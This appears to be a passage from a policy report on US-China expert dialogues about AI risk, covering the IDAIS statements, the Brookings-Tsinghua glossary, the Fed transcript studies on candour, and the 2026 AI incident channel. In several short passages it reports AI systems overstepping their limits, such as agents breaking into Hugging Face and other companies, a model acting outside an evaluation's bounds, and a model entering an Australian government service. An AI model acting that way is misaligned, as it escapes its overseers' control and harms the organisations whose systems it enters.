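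The requests became more detailed up to Venice, then narrower in London and probably easier for governments to accept. The full London statement, published by Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, does not propose a new international institution. It describes loss of control mainly as a future danger and says the immediate threat comes from criminals, terrorists and lone individuals, whom Washington and Beijing can both oppose without accusing each other.

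A drawback of the narrower approach is that the London signatories left aside the harder question from Venice of how one state could check another's claims about its most advanced systems. The red lines also remain hard to apply, since nobody has defined an "undue" increase in power. The line on cyberattacks is clearer, and the London statement reported that some AI systems could already carry out attacks that once took specialists weeks. But no government or international body has the job of deciding whether a system has crossed that line.

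### The Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue

The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have held a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. The American delegation has a strong government background. Its head, Colin Kahl, was the Pentagon's top policy official under President Biden (Brookings transcript, 2025). The Berggruen and Minderoo foundations pay for the meetings, which take place in neutral countries, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024).

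The two sides have met quietly, without trying to produce a joint public declaration after every meeting. Their best-known product, published in August 2024 and updated in January 2026, is a glossary of AI terms used in national security, with American and Chinese definitions side by side. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua participant, told China Daily that comparing definitions helped the two sides see where their views of the risks diverged. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* calls the glossary "a modest contribution", but one likely to survive political disruption because both sides can use it at home.

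Two delegations may agree to keep a human "in control" of a weapon and still disagree about whether one person can control a hundred drones. A glossary can reveal this difference before anyone signs an agreement.

In the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, an American participant, argues that the talks also let people explore ideas from which governments can distance themselves completely. Officials rarely have time for 100 hours of discussion or a 50-page study, so outsiders can do this work for them. Ryan Hass, another American participant, says progress has been "very jagged", with sudden improvements after meetings that seemed to achieve nothing. A funder who judged the dialogue by a single meeting could easily have cancelled it too soon.

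| | IDAIS | Brookings and Tsinghua |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Mainly AI scientists, with some policy and company people | Mainly national security specialists, many of them former officials |
| Countries | China, the United States, Canada, Britain and others | China and the United States |
| Main concern | Loss of control and catastrophic misuse | Military uses of AI, and the risk of unintended conflict |
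| Usual output | A signed public statement after each meeting | Quiet talks and a shared glossary |

The two overlap more than the table shows. The Berggruen Institute has supported both. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who founded the Tsinghua centre, signed three IDAIS statements.

### Whom to invite, and in what capacity

A dialogue needs both scientists, who can tell whether a proposal is technically possible, and former officials, who know whether a ministry could accept it. China-US Focus, a website on relations between the two countries, complains that most participants in Track 2 talks on AI come from foreign policy and the military, and that discussion of technical questions suffers as a result. IDAIS is open to the opposite criticism. Its Beijing statement would make access to world markets depend on an international audit, a major change in trade policy, but does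 not explain why any trade ministry would agree to it.

Company staff know what developers can do in practice, but may not be free to talk about it and may defend their employer. IDAIS has admitted a few from both China and the West. Organisers who invite company staff should include people from competing firms, so that they can challenge each other's accounts.

Participants can attend as individuals, as at Pugwash, or as delegates. The Amaldi Conferences, a similar series on arms control, bring together delegates from national academies of science. According to *Political Problems Facing Governments in Using Scientific Advice* (2008), their main aim is to keep scientists informed, so that parliaments and the media can check what government experts say with independent ones. A delegate can report back to an institution but must also avoid embarrassing it. For a first meeting between rivals,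 it is usually better for people to attend as individuals, because they can change their minds without asking permission.

### Who pays and where to meet

Government money would give a dialogue stability, but a Chinese scientist might look like a guest of the American state, or the reverse. Private donors avoid this problem but create others. Eaton openly sympathised with the Soviet Union, which gave American critics an easy target, and the Pugwash organisers soon looked for money elsewhere. Today's donors are less controversial, but Open Philanthropy's grants to the Safe AI Forum come from a programme on the risks of advanced AI, so it is unsurprising that IDAIS discusses catastrophe more than jobs. Money from several countries would help, though any Chinese contribution would raise its own questions.

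Meeting in a neutral country puts both delegations on equal terms and keeps them away from their own superiors. Meeting in a rival's capital makes it much easier to see officials, as IDAIS did in Beijing, but participants from that country may talk less freely there. IDAIS has done both, meeting twice in Britain, twice in China and once in Italy, but never in the United States. A session in Washington would be useful because IDAIS has found American officials the hardest to reach.

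Holding a meeting or publishing a statement just before a major AI event attracts attention, but it gives the participants a deadline they might prefer not to have. IDAIS published its first statement on the eve of the Bletchley summit and met in Shanghai just before China's main AI conference.

### What to quote and whether to issue a statement

An organiser can keep everything secret, apply the Chatham House Rule, publish an agreed text, or combine these approaches. The eighth round of a US-China dialogue on the digital economy, held in Beijing in October 2025, was off the record, but the organisers published the delegates' names and a set of joint recommendations (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, *Consensus Agreement*, 2025). Readers could see who backed the recommendations without learning what each delegate had argued.

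A public statement gives officials something to read and cite. It also protects scientists who want to raise the subject at home, since a researcher in Beijing can point to Yao's signature. But drafting takes up much of a two- or three-day meeting, and participants who know they will have to sign a statement tend to steer the conversation towards what they can sign. The most useful product of a private meeting may be a list of the points participants could not agree on, which a consensus statement leaves out.

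Organisers could reserve the first days for discussion, then invite only those who want a statement to stay and write it. People should be able to attend without signing. For a first meeting, when participants barely know one another, a glossary or a private note to each government may be a better goal than a declaration.

### Following up

IDAIS does some work between meetings. In March 2026, a month before the London meeting, a Safe AI Forum delegation visited Yao's college at Tsinghua to discuss safety research.

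IDAIS has been weaker at following up its own requests. In Beijing, the signatories promised to build on their list of red lines at later meetings, but the Venice and London statements added none. The later statements also did not report how governments had responded to the earlier ones. A short public record of each request, with any response from Washington, Beijing or the companies, would show participants where their effort was being wasted.

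Participants could work on smaller technical tasks between meetings. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) suggests that IDAIS take up the use of AI to improve AI safety, where the paper finds some common ground between the United States and China. A joint trial of automated safety tests on open-weight models would be a manageable start.

### Has any of this changed policy?

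The best-documented effect is access to Chinese officials, who met the scientists in Beijing and Shanghai. The Financial Times, quoted in Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks*, called the officials' presence in Beijing a signal of "tacit official endorsement". Around the time of the Shanghai meeting, Hinton also met Chen Jining, the city's party secretary and a member of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top 24 officials. Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised loss of control with Chinese officials, but the official accounts do not mention any specific risk.

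The claim that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" for the red lines is weaker evidence, because it comes from the organisers, who name no official. They also name no serving American official who received a briefing, so IDAIS seems to have better connections in Beijing than in Washington.

Similar wording in official texts at most suggests that a dialogue influenced them. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for measures "to forestall loss of control" and for early-warning and emergency-response systems, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The chair's statement of that year's World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) said AI should "always" remain under human control. These phrases resemble the IDAIS statements, but China's Global AI Governance Initiative had already called for lasting human control in October 2023, about two weeks before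 the first IDAIS statement. Chinese officials also use the language of early warning and emergency response for floods and epidemics.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory offers more convincing evidence of IDAIS's influence. In July 2025 it published a risk framework, written with Concordia AI, that combines red lines with early-warning indicators. The framework covers risks including cyberattacks, biological threats, self-replication and deception, and the laboratory used it to evaluate 18 models. Ten months earlier, two of the laboratory's researchers had signed the Venice statement, which used the same two-step structure. But the laboratory's director had suggested warning lines and red lines before the Venice meeting, and Western developers had similar frameworks, so IDAIS was probably one influence among several.

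Agreements between governments are even harder to attribute to a dialogue. In September 2026 China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Five months earlier, the London signatories had asked leading AI countries to share information on threats. But AI agents had broken into real companies' systems that summer, which gave both governments a more obvious reason to act.

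The same is true of an agreement in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This is close to the Brookings and Tsinghua group's subject, but the United States, Britain and France had made a similar promise in 2022, and American officials had publicly urged China to match it. Private talks may have helped Chinese experts understand the proposal, but the agreement can be explained without those talks.

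### Do the invited scientists already agree?

After the Beijing meeting, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord reported "remarkable agreement" on AI safety, according to Silicon UK. A critic would reply that the agreement was unsurprising, because Bengio, Russell and Hinton were already warning about catastrophe and people who dismiss such warnings have little reason to attend a meeting about them. Neither Yann LeCun nor Arvind Narayanan, two prominent sceptics, signed any of the first four statements.

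The objection is right that a statement from a self-selected group does not measure what AI researchers as a whole believe, and nobody should cite it as if it did. The statement is valuable because it shows who agrees across the border. Signatures from Yao and leading Chinese developers are some evidence that influential people in China take the danger seriously, which matters because many Americans assume that China would ignore any safety limit. Organisers could still invite one or two well-informed sceptics from each side, since governments would find an idea more persuasive if it had survived the sceptics' questions.

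### Can everyone speak freely?

Some of the Chinese institutes represented in Venice are state-funded and advise the government, according to a New York Times passage quoted in Slashdot's *AI Pioneers Call for Protections Against 'Catastrophic Risks'*. Their researchers cannot safely attack government policy in front of foreigners, and colleagues in the room may report what they say. Americans face limits too, such as security clearances and confidentiality agreements with AI companies, but their penalties for an awkward opinion are usually much lighter.

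Privacy only partly solves this problem, but constrained speakers can still be informative. If several scientists with government ties support a limit on AI, they probably expect their government to tolerate the idea. The Soviet scientists who backed the black boxes were also constrained, and their closeness to the state may have helped the proposal reach Khrushchev. Western participants should be more careful about interpreting silence. People in China may still be worried about the military's use of AI even if no Chinese participant mentions it.

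### What use is a statement that binds nobody?

No government has to follow an IDAIS statement. In 2023, scientists asked developers to spend a third of their research budgets on safety, but the request has not led developers to promise this.

Defenders of Track 2 talks mostly accept this. Edelman says such talks can offer governments better ideas but can never claim more access than official ones. *Promising Topics* finds evidence in Track 2 talks that the two governments could reach an initial consensus on which dangers to test for and where to set critical thresholds. This helps official negotiators prepare. It also gives participants a reason to prefer specific proposals, because a ministry can do very little with a general call for cooperation.

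### Could the talks help a rival?

A scientist explaining how to test a model for dangerous biological knowledge may also reveal how to produce such a model. A rival state could use the meetings to find talented people to recruit, or to encourage limits it does not intend to follow. The Senate staff who investigated Pugwash had similar worries.

Refusing to meet would not stop most of the knowledge from reaching the other side. American and Chinese researchers already work together more than those of any other pair of countries, including on AI safety, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* adds that "staying out of these conversations does not make the risk smaller", and that if Americans were absent, others would write the rules. The Institute had just taken part in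 such talks, so it was also defending its own work, but the argument is reasonable.

Ground rules can reduce much of the remaining danger. Participants can discuss only published research and leave out details of unreleased models, attack methods and dangerous biological experiments. They can also insist that any proposed limit apply to both countries and include a way to check compliance. Verification is an especially good subject for rivals because each side gains from a reliable method even if it expects the other to cheat.

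## Balancing official standing against candid discussion

An expert meeting has official standing when governments know who took part, can read a record of the work and can hold someone accountable for the result. A minister needs all three before relying on a finding in a negotiation with a rival government. But scientists who know their own ministry will read the record have reason to say less.

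Suppose a Chinese researcher at an international meeting believes that a leading laboratory in Beijing cannot reliably monitor its AI agents. If the researcher says so and the remark appears in official minutes, American officials can cite it, perhaps as a reason to sell China fewer chips. The researcher will foresee this and may keep quiet. If the meeting is secret, the researcher may speak, but then no government can cite the remark or check it.

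People hold back for different reasons, and no single remedy works for all of them. Some fear that a superior or a journalist will connect a remark with their name, and leaving names out of the minutes helps them. It does little for a diplomat under instruction, who is not allowed to concede a point even in private. An admission can also harm a country or company even when nobody knows who made it.

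### Privacy does not make an expert independent

Whether people say what they believe (candour) is a separate question from who controls their conclusions (independence). Yoshua Bengio makes the final decisions on the Safety Report and defends it in public, so he is independent without secrecy. An official at a completely private meeting may still follow a ministry's instructions. An employee of an AI company may describe the company's weaknesses more openly in private, but still depends on it for a salary.

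A panel accused of conflicts of interest therefore cannot answer the accusation by saying that its meetings are frank. Most of the disclosures that the UN Panel's critics want would not make its members less candid, because they would reveal nothing that members said in private.

### What happened when the Federal Reserve published its transcripts

The best measurements of how publicity affects frankness come from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates in the United States. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes. Members believed that only the minutes survived, but staff had also kept nearly verbatim transcripts.

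Most members learned this in October 1993, while Congressman Henry Gonzalez was pressing the Federal Reserve to be more open. Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chairman, had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and in 1995 it formally extended the policy to future meetings.

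Because the discovery surprised members, economists could compare meetings that members thought were private with meetings they expected the public to read about. Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, studied whether members became less willing to disagree with Greenspan. They looked at spoken disagreement because much of it didn't show up in the formal votes, which were nearly always unanimous.

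Greenspan would propose an interest rate, and the other members would then give their views. Meade and Stasavage studied meetings from 1989 to 1997 and found that members were less likely to disagree aloud after the 1993 change, even allowing for the state of the economy and the Fed's inflation forecasts (summarized in their piece for Naked Capitalism, *Did FOMC Transparency Lead to Overly Low Interest Rates?*, 2008). An earlier version of the study, Meade and Stasavage (2004), found this effect in disagreement over both interest rates and the committee's "bias", its signal about where rates might go next. In a VoxEU column, they added that members had often interrupted and made off-the-cuff remarks before 1993, and that prepared statements became more common afterward.

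### Fewer questions, but better preparation

A decade later, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, used software to analyse what each member talked about. They compared the four years before the change with the four years after, for the 19 people who were members when it happened. They also analysed the two main parts of each meeting separately. Members prepared for weeks for the discussion of the economy, but in the discussion of policy they had to react to Greenspan's proposal.

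They expected newcomers to change most, because people with short records have more to gain or lose from each public remark. The table shows their results for the policy discussion. Its right-hand column shows how much more a newcomer's behaviour changed than that of a colleague with 20 more years in the Fed, as a percentage of the average before the change.

| Measure, per member | Average change after 1993 | Extra change for newcomers |
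|---|---|---|
| Words spoken | +30% | No clear difference |
| Separate remarks | −16% | −34% |
| Questions asked | −29% | −52% |
| Numbers mentioned | +45% | +78% |
| Estimated chance of not dissenting | No clear change | +3.5% |

Members spoke at greater length but less often, and asked fewer questions. These averages are somewhat uncertain because the Fed began to edit its transcripts lightly after 1993 and may have removed short interjections. The comparison between newcomers and veterans is more reliable, since the editing and the state of the economy affected both groups. When Hansen and colleagues repeated the comparison for an imaginary change in October 1990, they found almost no effects.

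The evidence on dissent is weaker than the evidence on questions. The extra effect for newcomers is about three percentage points and comes from a statistical estimate based on the topics people discussed. When Hansen and colleagues instead used Meade and Stasavage's direct record of disagreement, the difference between newcomers and veterans was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

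Publicity also did some good. In the discussion of the economy, members used 53 percent more numbers, and newcomers raised a wider range of subjects than veterans, which suggests that they had prepared more. Newcomers' choice of topics also began to influence what their colleagues, particularly Greenspan, talked about. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the gain from better preparation was at least as important as the loss from conformity. They were judging how informative members' contributions were, and their finding doesn't show that the committee set better interest rates.

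One LSE article (2017) argued that greater transparency had not hurt the committee's deliberations, while another complained that "canned speeches" had largely replaced free discussion. The transcripts support the second article's account of how members talked, but they don't show whether the committee made worse decisions as a result.

### How far a central bank resembles a panel on AI

Like an AI panel, the committee consists of experts who have reputations to protect, discuss uncertain evidence, and prefer to appear united. In both, a strong chair can influence what other members are willing to say.

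But all the members of the Fed's committee worked for institutions in one country, with goals set by the same law. They had to reach a decision at every meeting, and the usual penalty for an awkward remark was embarrassment or a less impressive career. A Chinese or Russian scientist who contradicts the government may lose a job or the right to travel. An AI scientist can also decline to take part, which a member of the Fed's committee could hardly do. Publicity probably affects these scientists more than it did the Fed's committee, though nobody has measured this.

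The finding about newcomers may not carry over either. In Washington, long experience protected people because outsiders had already formed an opinion of them. A senior scientist in an authoritarian country may be harder to punish, but may also run an institute that depends on the government's goodwill.

The Fed's experience is also of little use for judging the Chatham House Rule. The comparison is between discussions that members thought were private and discussions they expected to be published word for word under their names. A published summary without names falls between the two and could have a much smaller effect than a named transcript.

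Organisers can still learn from the difference between the two parts of the Fed's meetings. Publicity improved prepared presentations but discouraged spontaneous exchanges. An AI panel could therefore publish the evidence its members present and keep the discussion that follows private. Greenspan also spoke first in the policy round, which gave everyone a position to agree with. A chair who speaks last, or asks members to write down their views beforehand, would reduce the pressure to conform without keeping anything secret.

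### What Washington and Beijing have disclosed

Official talks between the United States and China have considerable standing. The two governments first met to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American officials said beforehand that their controls on technology exports were not up for negotiation. At the meeting, the Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. Each government then published a short summary, but neither summary described an incident, a test result or an agreed measure. No second round followed under President Biden.

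Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold a new round of AI talks but released few details. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, instead report that the leaders discussed the idea in May without formalising it. The governments had published so little that careful reporters could disagree about whether the leaders had reached an agreement. The dates were still not final in July, and the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the meeting as the first US-China dialogue on AI under Trump's administration.

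US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work. The two sides left chip export controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

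Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". The American summary of the Geneva talks had also used the word "candid". Diplomats often use the word to mean that the two sides disagreed, and outsiders cannot check how frank anyone was.

Within a week, after Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments confirmed that they would set up a channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also confirmed a regular dialogue, which the White House called the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council called the "AI Dialogue", according to the official statements reprinted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The difference may only reflect Trump's dislike of the word "artificial", but it would matter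 if American officials later argued that the agreement did not cover an incident involving an ordinary AI system.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to discuss checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over important decisions. China's public summary mentioned neither subject, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A week after the speech, the governments had not disclosed who would staff the incident channel, which incidents would count, or what either side should do after an alert.

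Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told an American television channel that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, a broader subject than the nuclear decisions that Biden and Xi had covered in 2024. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying both that humans must take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that a human must be involved before any "major military operation". A general deciding whether to let software aim an air-defence gun would need to know which version the presidents meant, and a joint written text would settle it. Neither government seems to have reported whether the separate exchange planned for November took place.

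### What officials could not easily discuss

On 8 September, twelve days before the New York meeting, three American government agencies accused six Chinese companies of stealing capabilities from American models. They said the companies had probably acted with "Chinese government awareness". China called the accusation groundless. After that, a Chinese official could hardly discuss how those companies had trained their models, even in private. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that the governments might take up the companies' training methods and the use of AI in weapons later, once they trusted each other more.

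American officials were also limited in what they could say. Trump had written that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026), and had rejected calls to slow development. An American negotiator who said that a leading American model was unsafe would have given both Beijing and domestic critics an argument against the president's policy. By then, both countries had had AI safety incidents. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Kimi-K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had acted outside the intended limits of a safety evaluation.

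In the official talks, two presidents still committed their governments to a channel and to further meetings, which private experts cannot do. Before the summit, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University had argued in ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) that the leaders did not need a formal agreement and could simply create "political space" by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries. If a president says in public that loss of control is a shared problem, a scientist from that country can discuss it with foreigners at less risk. Official talks can therefore make unofficial ones more candid, even when the officials read from prepared notes.

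### Why an incident alert is hard to send

Suppose an American developer loses control of a model that then breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers. A quick alert from Washington could persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered an attack. But by sending it, Washington would also admit that an American company had failed, and it might reveal how the model got in.

The government receiving such a message may want more than reassurance. In July, Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat in China, argued for dialogue because it shows the United States where China is succeeding and failing. She asked whether Americans wanted to lose the ability to understand China's "vulnerabilities, much less how to exploit it", Chow reports. This is a good argument for persuading sceptics in Washington, but it would give a Chinese official who read it a good reason to disclose nothing.

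A direct line does not guarantee that anyone will answer. In 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore thinks the AI alert system is easily achievable but doubts that the two governments will use it effectively. He points out that it leaves out companies, which will often be the first to know when something goes wrong.

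Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University is more hopeful, because the two sides can set up a channel without trusting each other first. He recommends named contacts, incident categories and emergency procedures. EconoTimes reports that Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the governments still lack shared criteria for when to send a notice, so one of them could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

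Criteria agreed in advance would also make an alert less embarrassing. If every incident above a certain level requires a notice, sending one shows that a government is keeping its word, whereas a voluntary notice looks like an admission of fault. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, a new convention took this approach by obliging states to report nuclear accidents that could spread radiation across borders. However, AI incidents are easier to hide than Chernobyl was, since Swedish monitors detected the radiation before the Soviet government said anything.

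Regular contact on less dangerous matters would also help, as suggested by the title of Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*. Officials could exchange harmless test messages every month and report small incidents before they have to report a serious one.

### Six ways to protect speakers

An organiser can choose among several confidentiality rules or combine them.

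| Rule | What outsiders learn | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Publish names but no remarks | Who took part | Readers may assume that everyone listed agreed |
| Chatham House Rule | What people said, without names | Nobody can check a remark or judge the speaker's interests |
| Anonymous written dissent | The objection and, if the group wishes, how many people shared it | Colleagues cannot easily question the objector |
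| Delayed release | The full record, years later | The public learns too late, and speakers may still worry |
| Closed drafting with open review | The draft, the comments and the authors' replies | Review takes time, and the original argument stays hidden |
| Confidential annex | The main findings without the sensitive details | Some readers see evidence that others must take on trust |

Publishing the names of participants lets outsiders see whether a meeting had ten Americans and one African, or several people from the same company. It suits people who can safely attend but would be at risk if they spoke on the record. Some people face trouble just for meeting foreigners, so an organiser needs each person's consent before publishing their name.

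The Chatham House Rule lets participants share ideas outside the meeting, but it doesn't protect speakers from the other people in the room. It gives almost no protection to a Chinese participant who is afraid to speak candidly in front of a Chinese colleague. A smaller meeting or a private conversation between two people would protect that participant better.

Anonymous written dissent can protect panel members from their own colleagues. A named objection, like Ireland's in the Safety Report, is safe for a member whose government will not mind. A member from an authoritarian state may need to submit an unsigned objection to a person everyone trusts. The panel could then print it with the number of members who agreed.

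A vote count can still reveal how individuals voted. If all 40 members of a panel vote the same way, everyone knows how each of them voted. If a panel has two Chinese members and publishes its votes by country, readers can also tell how each of the two voted whenever they vote alike. A panel should therefore publish only totals and avoid describing the minority in ways that identify its members.

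Delayed release worked less well at the Fed than its supporters might have hoped, because members changed their behaviour even though their words would not be published for five years. Other central banks have waited longer. The European Central Bank keeps its older minutes closed for 30 years, according to Hansen and colleagues. The Bank of England publishes transcripts of its final decision meetings after eight years and keeps the earlier discussions private.

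Choosing how long to keep records closed is especially awkward for AI, because technical information may be out of date within a year, while a scientist may have to live under the same government for decades. A panel could publish the technical arguments without names after a few months and keep the full record closed for much longer. It could also avoid making a verbatim record at all, since no organiser can promise that a transcript will be safe from a hacker, a court or a future government. The members of the Fed's committee thought that no record of their words survived, until political pressure forced the Fed to open the archive.

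Closed drafting with open review suits assessments better than dialogues. Authors can try out an idea in private and drop it without embarrassment, and outsiders can then criticize the text that remains. This takes time, which an annual report on AI can barely spare. An assessment panel could ask for comments on only the most disputed findings and publish the replies after the report.

Confidential annexes are useful when publishing the facts would be dangerous, as with the details of an unrepaired flaw in widely used software. The International Atomic Energy Agency does something similar when it keeps inspectors' information about nuclear sites confidential and publishes its overall conclusions. This would be harder for an AI panel, because it has no inspectors and information shared with 193 governments would soon leak. Authors would also be tempted to use the annex to hide embarrassing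 findings. A simple safeguard is to state in the main report what kind of information the annex contains and why it is there.

None of these rules frees a participant from instructions. An organiser can only invite people who are not under instructions, or ask officials to spend part of the meeting discussing options their governments have not adopted.

### The case against confidentiality

Closed meetings make it easier for a company or a government to capture a group of experts. If a developer persuades a panel to define a "serious incident" so that the developer's own accidents rarely count, outsiders will see the definition but not the lobbying. Secrecy also lets the people who set the agenda leave out a subject, such as the treatment of workers who label data, without having to explain why.

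Smaller states also object that talks between the two AI powers can affect everyone. EconoTimes reports that in June 2026, during training and evaluation at OpenAI, one of the company's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. Australia would not have received a warning through an alert channel between Washington and Beijing. If the two governments decide privately which incidents deserve a warning, other countries may have to accept their definition.

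Defenders of confidentiality can reply that open meetings often move the bargaining elsewhere rather than end it. An American law discourages federal bodies from making decisions in secret, and the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee tries to follow its spirit. But when Alan Greenspan was chairman, he used to visit other governors in their offices in the week before a meeting to tell them which way he was leaning. If an AI panel broadcast its sessions, members would probably settle difficult points by telephone, excluding some of their colleagues as well as the public.

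Privacy may also make it easier for scientists from countries that depend on American chips or Chinese loans to criticise Washington or Beijing. This works only if those scientists attend, so it supports giving smaller states seats in closed meetings but does not justify a meeting of the two great powers alone.

The objection about agendas is harder to answer, but answering it does not require publishing what people said. A group can announce its subjects in advance, accept outside suggestions and say which ones it rejected. Full secrecy is easiest to defend for a first meeting between rivals, or for information that would help an attacker. It becomes harder to defend as a group gains influence, because people affected by the group's advice have a right to know how the group arrived at it.

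### When an "unofficial" participant is partly official

A retired professor who pays their own way and reports to nobody is clearly unofficial, but many other participants are partly official. China's public universities work under the leadership of Communist Party committees, and their researchers may need permission to travel and may have to report back afterwards. Scientists at American national laboratories also need approval for much of their foreign contact. An employee of an AI company may have no government ties but may need a lawyer's permission to describe an unreleased model.

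Organisers should not exclude experts with ties to government, but a label such as "personal capacity" can mislead the other participants. They may mistake a professor's own idea for a signal from Beijing, or the reverse.

Before the meeting, it helps to ask each participant who approved the trip, who expects a report, which subjects are off limits, and whether they may disagree with their employer in front of others. The answers will rarely be complete, and a written record of them could get someone into trouble. An organiser can therefore ask in conversation, keep no notes, and tell the whole group only that some of those present will report back on the meeting.

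## Connecting a dialogue to an assessment

An assessment must be based on published evidence, while scientists in a closed meeting can discuss things they have seen but cannot publish. An organiser who connects the two wants to use the private knowledge to improve the report without letting unsupported claims into it.

### What each can offer the other

A dialogue can often help an assessment most by giving it a question to investigate. For example, a researcher who trains models may know that a standard safety test has stopped working, months before anyone publishes this. The researcher may not be free to share the results, but can suggest that panel members look closely at the test. The panel members can then search for published evidence or publicly ask developers for it.

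Closed talks can also help experts identify what they disagree about. Suppose a Chinese and an American expert disagree about whether a company should make a model available for anyone to download. They may disagree about what the model can do, how easily users could remove its safeguards, or how much risk is acceptable. Research can help with the first two questions, but it can't settle how much risk a government should accept. In public, both experts might defend their country's policy, and an assessment would then record a vague dispute without identifying the specific disagreements behind it.

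In return, an assessment gives a dialogue agreed facts and definitions. With the facts agreed, participants don't have to spend the first morning establishing what current models can do. Definitions need more care, because the UN Panel and the Safety Report define "loss of control" differently, so a group discussing it should say which definition it is using. Participants can also cite a published assessment at home, whereas repeating a remark from a closed meeting might break a promise of confidentiality.

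### Five ways to connect them

**Shared members** are the simplest link, because a scientist who attends a dialogue and sits on a panel carries ideas between them without any formal arrangement. But readers may mistake one person's opinion, repeated in several places, for agreement among several groups.

**Submitting a statement as evidence** creates a clear public record. The UN invited written contributions before the July 2026 Global Dialogue, according to IISD's *UN Calls for Inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, and a panel could do the same for its report. But a joint statement shows only what its signatories believe. The UN Panel could cite an IDAIS statement to show that prominent Chinese and Western scientists fear AI-enabled cyberattacks, but it would need other evidence that the fear is justified.

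**A closed workshop before drafting** works well because nobody has yet committed to a text. AI Safety Connect, which holds meetings at AI summits and the UN General Assembly, ran a closed workshop in New Delhi in February 2026. It also held private scientific dialogues with senior people from industry and promised to publish the findings, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). But whoever chooses the participants can steer the report before outsiders know that work has begun.

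**A closed session on disputed passages** is held later, after reviewers have objected to particular sentences. Authors and critics can admit weaknesses in their arguments more easily in private. But the session could turn into a secret version of the IPCC's line-by-line negotiation, so participants should be able to suggest wording but not decide on it.

**A dialogue after publication** cannot distort the report, because the text is already final. Officials and experts can discuss what the findings mean for their countries, including options that no minister could yet mention in public, but any mistakes they find cannot be corrected until the next edition. Organisers can also give everyone the same reading beforehand. For a dialogue on 23 July 2026, Brookings sent participants a background paper on that summer's AI summits. It also published the paper, so outsiders can see what participants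 were given.

### Villach and the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases

Climate scientists tried several of these links in the 1980s. In 1980 the Swedish meteorologist Bert Bolin chaired a small meeting on carbon dioxide in Villach, Austria, but few people saw its conclusions. According to the International Science Council, Bolin and other participants decided on the train home that they needed something bigger. The UN Environment Programme soon started a broader international study.

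In October 1985 scientists from 29 countries, attending as individuals, returned to Villach to discuss the results. They warned that in the first half of the next century the world could warm more than ever before in human history, and asked governments to consider action, perhaps even a "global convention".

Franz (1997), in *The Development of an International Agenda for Climate Change*, found that the science had changed little, but the scientists at Villach gave known facts new emphasis and drew more urgent policy conclusions from them. Franz attributes this change partly to the unusual mix of people at the meeting and partly to a new sense that governments might act on global environmental problems. Several participants then promoted the conclusions at other meetings, and it helped that an international group had reached them.

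The conference also asked for a task force. In 1986 the UN Environment Programme, the World Meteorological Organization and the International Council of Scientific Unions created the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases. Its seven members included Bolin and the Soviet physicist Georgy Golitsyn. An account published by the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, suggests that the Advisory Group's main achievement may have been to provide "official auspices". In 1987 experts met in Villach and in Bellagio, Italy, and discussed both science and targets, including a limit on warming of 0.1°C per decade. In June 1988 a conference in Toronto called for a 20 percent cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005.

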